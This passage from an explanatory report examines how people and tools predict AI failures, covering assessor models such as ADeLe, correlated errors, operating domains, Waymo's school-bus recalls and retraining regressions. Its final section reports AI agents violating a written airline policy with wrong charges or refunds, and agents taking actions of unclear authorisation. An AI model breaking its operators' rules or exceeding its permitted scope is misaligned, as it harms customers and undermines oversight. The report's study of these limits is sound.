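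To analyse the estimates, they used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of a question. If a is the ability and d the difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Kelly and colleagues fitted the same formula to the participants' estimates, so that *a* represented the ability a participant believed the other player had. They fitted it once with a single ability for all topics and once with a separate ability for each topic.

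The version with separate abilities fitted better, so participants noticed that the other player was stronger on some topics than others. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round of feedback on the weaker AI players, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low.

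Participants also overestimated the AI overall. Those who received no feedback expected it to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Feedback corrected most of this, but after 16 sets participants still rated the stronger AI players about 0.6 questions higher than equally good people.

Someone who expects an AI to be similarly good at different tasks will take a good spreadsheet analysis as evidence that the AI also read the interviews well. Some of the consultants who used GPT-4 may have reasoned this way. But Kelly and colleagues tested only one kind of task, in January 2023, and people who have used chatbots every day since then may have different expectations.

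### Experts who knew what was predictable

People did much better in a study of scientific predictions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The results were published after 31 March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data, and the models could not search the web. A separate group of human experts answered questions in their own subfields. Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

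The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and the experts about 20%, but the experts were better at judging which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible to answer and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better at indicating which answers were right.

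All the models tended to do better on questions that experts rated as easier or more feasible to predict. A laboratory deciding which of a model's predictions to act on would therefore learn more from these ratings than from the model's assessment of its own answers.

This help is limited in two ways. If the experts were right 20% of the time overall, 80% of the time at the top rating and at least 5% of the time at every other rating, the top rating can have covered at most a fifth of the questions. For most of the others, the expert would advise running the experiment. The experts also judged the questions without regard to any particular model. They could recognise a result that followed from established principles, and the models often knew those principles too. Recognising such results wouldn't help anyone foresee that a model will solve one football problem and fail the next. The difficulty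 ratings in Zhou and colleagues' human studies had the same limit.

### When a machine fails at something easy

Research on older automation suggests that people who see a machine fail at an easy task assume it must be worse at hard ones. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006), people searched for targets on a screen with the help of an automated aid. For some participants the aid made mistakes on easy searches, and for others only on difficult ones. Those who saw it fail on easy searches trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult searches, where they most needed it, and they performed worse overall.

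If this also holds for generative AI, people should be especially reluctant to use a system with uneven abilities. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on a series of new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

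Seeing more errors reduced the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

Judging by their bids, participants reacted rather weakly to what they had seen. A tool with a 90% chance of earning 50 cents is worth 45 cents, and one with a 50% chance is worth 25 cents. If nothing else mattered, bids should have fallen by 20 cents when the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%, but they fell by six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so many may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

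We also can't tell from an average bid whether people learned where the tool fails. Suppose one participant has correctly learned that her tool fails on simple diagrams, so she bids high on complex ones and almost nothing on simple ones. Another has correctly learned the reverse pattern and does the opposite. Because the new diagrams included two simple ones, two complex ones and four in between, both participants could make the same average bid, and so could two people who had learned nothing. To tell these cases apart, we would need to compare the bids diagram by diagram.

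Easy errors did seem to affect what people thought of the tool. In a questionnaire, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell further after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors also bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. They also cite two earlier experiments, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought a system was less accurate if its mistakes were on easy tasks. Madhavan and colleagues' result therefore seems to hold for people's opinions of a learned system, but it is less clear whether it holds for how much they use one.

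Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept an odd pattern of errors if the pattern is clear enough, as they do with a pocket calculator. In their experiment, the errors depended on how complex the diagram was, which anyone could see. They expect that errors with a hidden cause, such as unusual characters in the labels, would put people off more, but have not yet tested this. Bansal and colleagues' results are consistent with the suggestion, since workers in their study coped well with any error they could tie to a visible feature.

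### Watching a machine that seldom fails

An overseer who can't predict an error may still notice it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested this in a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults, some of which it missed. For some participants, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were much worse than those with the variable one at noticing the faults it missed. When participants only had to watch for faults, they noticed them easily with either system.

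This result concerns human attention, so it should apply to learned systems as well. The variable automation, which kept people alert, had ten-minute spells in which it obviously did badly. A learned classifier may also have uneven abilities, but if it gets 2% of its photographs wrong every hour, in no visible order, it would seem to its operator much more like the steady system. If so, its errors would be hard to predict and people would also stop looking for them. This is an inference, because the 1993 experiment did not use a learned system.

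A chatbot's failures may be even harder to notice. The participants in the simulator could see an engine fault by looking at the gauges, but people can't check many of a chatbot's answers at a glance.

### Do AI mistakes lack a pattern?

Endsley, a human factors specialist, argues in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that better AI makes this kind of oversight harder. Her title refers to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job but takes away the practice they need to do them. Endsley argues that the more capable and adaptive an AI system is, the harder it is for people to understand it, learn its limits and know when to use it. She adds that the more naturally a system communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

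Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different Than Human Mistakes* (2025) that people's mistakes tend to cluster around things they don't know well, and often come with signs of doubt or tiredness. Institutions have had centuries to devise protections against these mistakes, such as marking the correct limb before an operation. Language models, they say, seem to make mistakes at random times, on any topic, and with undiminished confidence. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), Saßmannshausen and Wagener likewise argue that people misjudge these systems because they carry over expectations from predictable machines and human colleagues. Their paper is a theoretical review and reports no experiment of its own.

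The claim about confidence fits the evidence well. In *SciPredict*, the models were as likely to be wrong when they were confident as when they were not, while the human experts could tell which of their own predictions were weak.

The experts' ratings separated the questions that models tended to get right from those they tended to get wrong, which would have been impossible if errors were spread evenly over all questions. The claim that mistakes come at random is therefore too strong, though Schneier and Sanders are closer to the truth about individual answers. Knowing that a question is easy makes an error less likely, but it doesn't reveal which easy questions a model will get wrong. The results from the last version of Marvin suggest that people may struggle even with a strong pattern if it has exceptions on both sides, and the patterns in language models' errors are usually much weaker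 than 85% against 15%.

Endsley's claim that people understand more capable systems less well is harder to test, because more capable systems also make fewer mistakes. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Vafa and colleagues found that people's confidence in wrong answers differed by only a point or two between the strongest and weakest models. On that evidence, people understood the failures of the weak models no better than those of the strong ones. Endsley's point about natural language is easier to accept, because Zhou and colleagues found that newer models' wrong answers were plausible.

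Some of the difficulty also comes from the people making the predictions. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI players had much the same strengths and weaknesses as the human players, yet participants judged the AI players less accurately. Sarter and Woods found with pilots that even a complete set of written rules doesn't guarantee good predictions, but an instructor can at least teach the rules. To correct the judgments of Kelly and colleagues' participants, someone would have to measure each AI's score on each topic, show participants the results, and repeat this whenever the model changed.

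## Can testing and statistics foresee the failures that people miss?

Testing can measure how often a system fails even if nobody can predict which inputs it will get wrong. A developer who wants to know how often the street-camera classifier fails doesn't have to understand how it works. The developer draws photographs at random, counts the errors, and calculates how far luck could have shifted the count. If a share p of n test cases are errors, the 95% margin on p is about

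1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For 200 errors in 10,000 photographs, the margin of error is 0.27 percentage points. Four times as many photographs would halve it. If the camera takes 5,000 photographs a day, its operator can expect about 100 wrong labels a day and plan for them without knowing which photographs will be mislabeled.

Nobody can make the same kind of forecast about the next design fault in a conventional program. A well-tested program has usually passed all its tests, so engineers have no errors to count and can only put an upper limit on its failure rate, of about 3/n after n tests. Britain's flight-planning system had processed more than 15 million plans before the flight to Paris stopped it. From that record, an engineer could have been 95% confident that fewer than one plan in five million would have this effect. The estimate would have been little use, because a single plan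 could do so much damage and nobody could tell from the count which plan it would be.

The failure rate of learned systems is more predictable largely because it is higher. If a classifier made only one error in a billion photographs, its failure rate would be as hard to measure as an autopilot's. Measuring the failure rate of a conventional program would be as easy as measuring the street camera's if the program failed on 2% of its inputs.

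### When the test doesn't match the street

The margin of 0.27 points covers only random sampling error. It assumes that the developer drew the test cases at random from the conditions in which the classifier will operate.

Take the version of the classifier that gets half of its photographs of wheelchair users wrong, but only 1.5% of the others. Wheelchair users appear in 1% of the test photographs, so the test error is 2%. Now the city installs the camera outside a rehabilitation clinic, where they appear in 20% of photographs. The error rate becomes

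0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1.5% = 11.2%,

more than five times the test result and far outside the margin, although the classifier has not changed.

An operator who knew the error rate for each group and the new mix could have calculated this in advance. But the test included only a hundred photographs of wheelchair users, so the 50% error rate has a margin of error of about ten points, and the forecast for the clinic ranges from about 9% to 13%. With a thousand such photographs, the margin would shrink to three points. A tester who suspects that a group matters should collect more examples of it than ordinary use would provide, and weight the results afterwards.

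Engineered systems need representative tests too, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed.

The condition is hardest to meet for a chatbot, because people keep finding new uses for it. The ADeLe Team, which developed a way of evaluating language models, argues that relying on an average score means assuming that the test matches the use, and that this is no longer true for general-purpose AI.

### A model that predicts another model's mistakes

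An average error rate gives every question the same chance of failure. To predict failures on individual questions, researchers train a second model, called an assessor. They test the first model on thousands of questions with known answers, record which ones it gets right, and train the assessor to predict those results from the questions. The assessor can then estimate the chance of success on a new question before the first model attempts it. A company could use the estimate to send a risky question to a better model or to a person.

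Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built assessors from ratings of what each question demands. Their method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". (Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study of language models' errors on addition and anagrams.)

The researchers wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two are atypicality (how unusual a question is) and volume (how much work it involves). An exercise with ten easy additions has a higher volume than an exercise with one, but requires no more skill in arithmetic. A separate measure from 0 to 100 shows how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question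 right by luck.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) could solve a question at level l, so one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The levels are still rough. The researchers suggest that the Sally–Anne test might be level 4 for understanding other minds. Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the person being tested must say where Sally will look for it. By the rule, only one person in 1,000 should pass, but most five-year-olds do. The researchers leave proper calibration to future work. An assessor can still learn from a badly labelled scale, as long as questions at higher levels are harder for the model.

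GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on the 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 question-and-scale pairs, with three of them rating each pair, and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good agreement.

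The ratings give each benchmark a demand profile, which shows how many of its questions fall at each level of each scale. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions and gave each model an ability profile, in three steps:

1. For each scale and level, they selected the questions on which no other scale had a higher level, so that the demand they were studying was at least as high as any other.
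2. They calculated the share of these questions that the model got right and fitted an S-shaped curve, which falls as the level rises.
3. They took as the model's ability the level at which the curve passes 50%.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and averaged 62% on the 3,785 questions used to measure it. Repeating each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times would bring the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. An ability profile therefore avoids part of the problem of a changing mix of questions.

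Profiles can also explain results that seem to conflict. One small model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities on three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands levels of 0 to 2 on those scales, while a typical hard OlymMATH question demands about 4, sometimes 5.

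### How well did the assessors do?

The main assessor was a random forest, a large set of decision trees, whose only inputs were the 18 demand levels and the measure of guessability. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each language model. They compared these forests with two assessors that worked from the text of the question. One was a small Llama model that they trained further for this purpose, and the other used an average of numerical codes for the words.

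On held-back questions from familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor had an average discrimination of 0.84, meaning it would rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong 84% of the time. The Llama assessor did equally well. Predicting from average accuracy alone would give 0.5. When the researchers left whole tasks out of the training, the demand-based assessor scored 0.81, the Llama one 0.79 and the word-based one 0.74. When they left out whole benchmarks, the demand-based assessor fell to 0.75, and the other two fell much further. The demand-based assessor's probabilities were also well calibrated, with an error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

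Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper is 0.882, the discrimination score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. That score measures ranking, not the percentage of predictions that were right.

To see what these figures mean for an overseer, suppose that the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres g standard deviations apart. Then

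discrimination = Φ(g / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A discrimination of 0.84 requires a gap of about 1.41. Now suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the overseer has time to check the 200 with the lowest predicted chance of success.

| Questions | Discrimination | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, checked at random | 0.50 | 20 | 80 |
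| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | about 49 | about 51 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | about 59 | about 41 |
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | about 64 | about 36 |

With the assessor, an overseer finds two or three times as many errors in the same time. Even in the best case, more than a third of the errors are in answers that nobody checks. No people made the same predictions in the experiment, so it can't show how much better an assessor does than a person.

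### Where the predictions run out

Each assessor is trained on one model's record. When a developer replaces or retrains the model, someone has to run the questions again, because even models with equal test scores can fail in different places, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives similar profiles with less computing. The most accurate of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, dates from December 2024, and the set contains few questions hard enough to reveal the limits of such a model, let alone a newer one.

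The questions are also clearer and easier to grade than the ones people ask. The researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones. They then removed questions that seemed ambiguous or subjective, questions whose listed answers seemed wrong, and questions where two language models disagreed about the grading. These removals cut more than a quarter of the original 21,996 questions. This was reasonable, since a wrong answer key would make any prediction look bad, but a customer's question to an airline is often ambiguous and has no answer key.

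Some of the assessors' success may depend on the format of benchmarks. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that an assessor using only atypicality, volume and guessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Users rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions outside of tests. But an assessor without these three measures reached 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.73 on new benchmarks, so most of the predictive power remained.

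Demand levels can't explain failures that depend on wording. "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" have the same demand levels, so the assessor would normally predict the same chance of success for both, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong. The supplement lists this sensitivity to phrasing among the causes of unpredictability, along with lucky guesses, memorised questions and randomness in the models.

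A method that uses the model's own processing could in principle tell the two phrasings apart, because the model processes them differently. Kadavath and colleagues (described in the supplement) trained language models to estimate, before giving any particular answer, their chance of answering a question correctly. In one version, they added an output to the network for this estimate. The drawback is that a customer who reaches a model only through a website can't add an output to it, whereas an assessor needs only the questions and a record of past results.

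Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 doctoral thesis by Schellaert as evidence that a model's own uncertainty estimates are no better than those of external assessors. Schellaert has developed assessors with several of the ADeLe researchers, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

### When two models make the same mistake

An overseer could instead ask a second model to check the first. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model will correctly answer about 90 of the 100 questions the first got wrong, and the disagreement will expose those errors. If the second model is wrong on 60 of those 100, it can expose only 40, although its overall accuracy is still 90%. Where both give the same wrong answer, their agreement makes the overseer more confident in it.

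According to the ADeLe supplement, Siska and colleagues found a non-random correlation between language models' results across benchmark questions, and common points of failure partly explained it. Accounting for this correlation could change how models ranked on major benchmarks.

The ADeLe results suggest one reason why different models may fail together. Success tended to fall as demands rose, and the assessors for all three families of models relied heavily on the same three measures: guessability, abstract thinking, and the ability to recognise what one doesn't know. If the same questions are hard for different models, the models will fail together more often than they would by chance, as Littlewood and Strigini argued for conventional programs. But the results describe each model separately, so they don't show how often two models give the same wrong answer. An overseer using one model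 to check another would have to measure that overlap on the questions the pair will face.

Shared errors could also affect the ADeLe study itself. GPT-4o rated the questions, helped remove bad ones, and graded the answers, including its own, alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If both graders made the same error as the model they were grading, they would mark its answer correct. A manual check found that 98 of 100 grades were right, which limits how common such mistakes can be. The researchers also repeated the ratings with a different model, DeepSeek-V3, and the assessors predicted about as well, so their accuracy doesn't depend on using GPT-4o's ratings.

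### Should predictability be a design goal?

In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Lexin Zhou and others argue that developers should aim for predictability as well as performance. When the stakes are high, they say, being able to anticipate success in each case matters more than unpredictable gains in average performance.

A less accurate model can give better results if its errors are easier to predict. In a hypothetical example, a company has enough staff to check 200 of a model's 1,000 answers. Model S answers 850 questions correctly, and all 150 of its errors fall among 200 questions that an assessor flags. If the staff check those 200 answers and make no mistakes themselves, no errors remain. Model T answers 950 correctly, but its 50 errors follow no pattern that anyone can find. The staff can only check 200 of its answers at random, so they find about 10 errors and miss about 40.

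Without the staff, S makes three times as many errors as T. Predictability is valuable only if someone can act on the warning, and a driverless car at 100 km/h, for example, can't hand every doubtful scene to a person.

Real models may also differ much less in predictability than S and T. In the preprint of the ADeLe paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that on familiar tasks GPT-4o had an accuracy of 71% and a discrimination of 0.88, while o1 had 84% and 0.85. GPT-4o's failures were slightly easier to predict. But if an overseer checked the 200 least promising of 1,000 answers from each model, about 130 errors would remain for GPT-4o and about 60 for o1, according to the bell-curve calculation. On these figures, the gain in accuracy matters far more than the small loss in discrimination.

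The comparison might change on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, discrimination fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason step by step before answering, such as o1, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They suspect that a shortage of very hard questions partly explains this difference, in which case a test set with more of them would narrow it.

A developer who pursued only predictability could end up with a useless model, since a model that gets everything wrong is perfectly predictable. PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, addresses this by evaluating a language model's performance together with how well an assessor can predict it.

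## Can a learned system be held to a declared operating envelope, and repaired when it fails?

Even if nobody can tell which inputs a model will get wrong, its operator can decide where to use it. A city could run the street-camera classifier only by day, when it errs on 1% of photographs instead of 10%. Developers of driverless cars and regulators of aircraft have turned this idea into a formal requirement that the developer declare the conditions in which a learned system may operate and gather evidence that it works there. This restores part of what the water tank's specification provided, because it establishes where the system may run, though not what it will do there.

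### Domains for driverless cars

SAE International's engineering standard J3016 defines levels of driving automation. At Level 4, the car does all the driving and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, but only within set limits called the operational design domain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road-safety regulator, defines this domain as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". They can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic.

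A self-driving car's operating domain might cover streets in one city with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain. An operator can check these conditions with a map and a weather report. But even on a street that meets them all, the car may not detect a man in a grey coat in front of a grey wall, so it can fail without leaving its domain.

ISO 21448, a car-industry standard published in 2022, deals with this problem. The older ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when something malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a mistake in the code. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise with no component broken, because the function itself isn't good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios into four groups, illustrated here with invented examples:

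| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for pedestrians in clear daylight, as its developers have confirmed | The developers know that low sun can blind the camera |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a street full of balloons, but the car would cope | Nobody has realised that the car misses grey coats against grey walls |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe groups. They can deal with a known hazard by improving the system or by excluding the situation from its domain. They have to find an unknown hazard first, through analysis, simulation or driving. Nobody can list the hazards that remain unknown, but developers can use a fleet's record to estimate an upper limit on how often they occur. By the 3/n formula, if a fleet drives two million miles without meeting a new hazard, developers can be 95% confident that such hazards occur less than once in about 670,000 miles. This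 estimate applies only to the same roads and software, so a major update weakens the evidence.

### Aviation rules in draft

Aviation regulators are adopting the same approach, but in late 2026 the main documents were still drafts. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), says that a developer should provide evidence that a learned system works safely "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes how the developer chose and labelled the data, how the system copes with disturbances, and how it will be monitored in use. EASA acknowledges that engineers may not be able to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by breaking requirements into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems.

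EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and wider guidance in June 2026. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) states that the approach depends on defining an operational domain and a separate design domain for the learned component. For example, a landing aid might be approved for any airport in Europe, but its runway-recognition model only for paved runways seen from less than five kilometres away.

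The industry's own standard, which SAE and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, have been developing jointly since 2019, is more cautious. The seventh draft, described in the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), limits the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could do, from level A, for catastrophic failures, down to level E. The draft covers nothing more critical than level C, which is for failures that are serious but not expected to cause a crash.

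The slides describe safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. The standard would thus allow a failure region inside the envelope if failures there are rare enough given the harm they could do. With this approach, the restriction to level C makes sense, because testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that the most critical functions need. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, but a later copy of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

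### Driverless cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to do the same, but in autumn 2025 some of them stopped or slowed down and then drove on while the sign was still out.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the actions of other road users. The new predictions sometimes caused the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and move the car out of the way, which had not happened before the update.

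The first event that Waymo traced to this cause happened on 22 September. That day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus and past children getting off. A news report of that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. Waymo's engineers noticed such events becoming more frequent, found the cause that month, and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company formally recalled the software in December. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

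The cars were almost certainly inside their operational design domain. School buses are a routine part of city traffic, Waymo had designed a response to them, and its report describes faulty behaviour rather than a car operating outside its limits. NHTSA asked Waymo to state, for each incident, whether the car was within its domain. Knowing the domain's boundary did not help anyone foresee the failure. In the terms of ISO 21448, a waiting car whose software classified it as blocking the bus was an unknown unsafe scenario until the engineers found it.

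Testing could easily have missed a failure this rare. Waymo said its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). If there were 3,000 encounters a week and one ended in a violation, software with that failure rate would have a 72% chance of completing 1,000 realistic test encounters without a violation.

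The failure is also hard to attribute to machine learning. Waymo's report mentions a new prediction method but doesn't say whether anyone retrained a model. The harmful step came from combining the new predictions with an existing feature that had a reasonable purpose. Ariane 5 was lost through a similar combination of old alignment code and a new trajectory, neither of which involved machine learning.

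### Violations after the correction

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and said that five of them came in November, after Waymo had begun to update its software. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, three days before the district wrote its letter, and some of the cars involved may still have had the old version.

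That explanation can't account for a violation on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the event, which happened on a clear, dry morning in Austin. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop signs were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed it.

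The car stopped and sent a question to a person, as an overseer would want an uncertain system to do, but the person gave the wrong answer. EASA's paper warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The immediate cause also seems to differ from the one Waymo corrected in November, so the correction may have fixed the original fault and still left cars passing school buses. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

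In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the correction was in every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, but a citation count is an uncertain measure because it omits violations that nobody cited.

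### Repair by shrinking the domain

An operator can also respond to a failure by keeping the system away from the conditions that caused it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and carried on. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it changed its cars' permitted operating conditions the same day. While still developing a permanent remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher.

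This kind of repair is quick because nobody has to understand why the model failed. It requires only a condition that people can recognise beforehand and that covers most of the danger. For floods, that condition is heavy rain in low-lying places. For school buses, it is the time of day, since they run at regular hours, and the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads around schools when students were arriving or leaving. Waymo declined because it believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

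Each condition excluded from the operating envelope reduces the service the system provides. For some failures, no useful exclusion exists. For example, a city can't switch off its pedestrian detector whenever a man in a grey coat is about to walk past a grey wall, because recognizing that situation would require a working pedestrian detector.

### What retraining can break

Developers usually try to remove such a failure from the model itself by adding examples of it to the training data and training again. A programmer can often correct a conventional fault in one place in the code, though the change may cause a regression, a new failure in something that used to work. Retraining carries a greater risk of regressions because each parameter affects the output for many inputs.

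A very small classifier shows how this happens. Suppose it measures two things about an object in a photograph: how upright its outline is, u, and how closely it blends into the background, b, each from 0 to 1. It reports a pedestrian if

2u − 2b − 0.5 > 0.

The man in the grey coat has u = 1 and b = 1, so he scores −0.5 and the classifier misses him. A grey drainpipe on the same wall has u = 0.9 and b = 1. It scores −0.7, which is correct. Now a training step raises the man's score by adding 0.5 to each weight, so the rule becomes

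2.5u − 1.5b − 0.5 > 0.

The man scores 0.5 and the classifier detects him. But the drainpipe now scores 0.25, so the classifier reports it as a pedestrian. A programmer could have written an exception for the man without affecting the drainpipe, but the classifier has nowhere to store an exception separately. Real developers train on many examples at once, and including a few drainpipes would make this mistake less likely. Those examples do less to prevent errors on objects unlike anything in the training set.

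*Positive-Congruent Training*, published in 2021 by Yan, Xiong and colleagues, calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The usual accuracy figures don't reveal how many there are. Suppose the street-camera classifier made 200 errors on 10,000 photographs and its replacement makes 150:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,740 | 60 |
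| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 |

The improvement of 50 is the difference between 110 repairs and 60 negative flips. The same two error totals could result from any number of negative flips between 0 and 150. To count the negative flips, developers have to run both models on the same photographs and compare the results one by one.

Negative flips do more harm when people have learned where the old model fails. If a model makes 100 errors in a batch of photographs, all of them at night, an overseer who checks every night photograph will catch them all. A new model makes only 50 errors on the same batch, but 30 of them are in daytime photographs. If the overseer still checks only the night photographs, those 30 errors will get through.

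In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make the AI more accurate but the team of person and AI less successful, if it introduced errors where people had come to trust the system. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example above, that is 9,740 out of 9,800, or 99.4%. In their tests on predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates.

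Both groups propose training the new model with a higher penalty for errors on cases that the old one got right. This reduces negative flips but can lower accuracy somewhat, since the new model has less freedom to depart from the old one. It also protects only the kinds of case that the developers have kept. Even then, to be 95% confident that an update breaks fewer than one in 10,000 of the cases that used to work, a tester would need to run about 30,000 of those cases, drawn from ordinary use, and find no negative flips.

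### Limits written in words

Developers often state an AI agent's operating envelope as permissions and instructions. Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools the agent can reach, and conventional software can enforce them. But an instruction, such as one to work only on this month's invoices, limits the agent only if the model follows it, and models don't always do so. When Rabanser and colleagues gave agents an airline's written policy to follow, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke fewer rules than earlier ones.

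It is also harder to check whether an agent has stayed within its instructions than whether a self-driving car has stayed within its domain. A map is enough to tell whether a taxi has left Austin. But an agent told to do "whatever is needed to settle these invoices" may email a supplier, change a payment date or open last year's accounts, and reasonable managers could disagree about which of those actions it was authorised to take.
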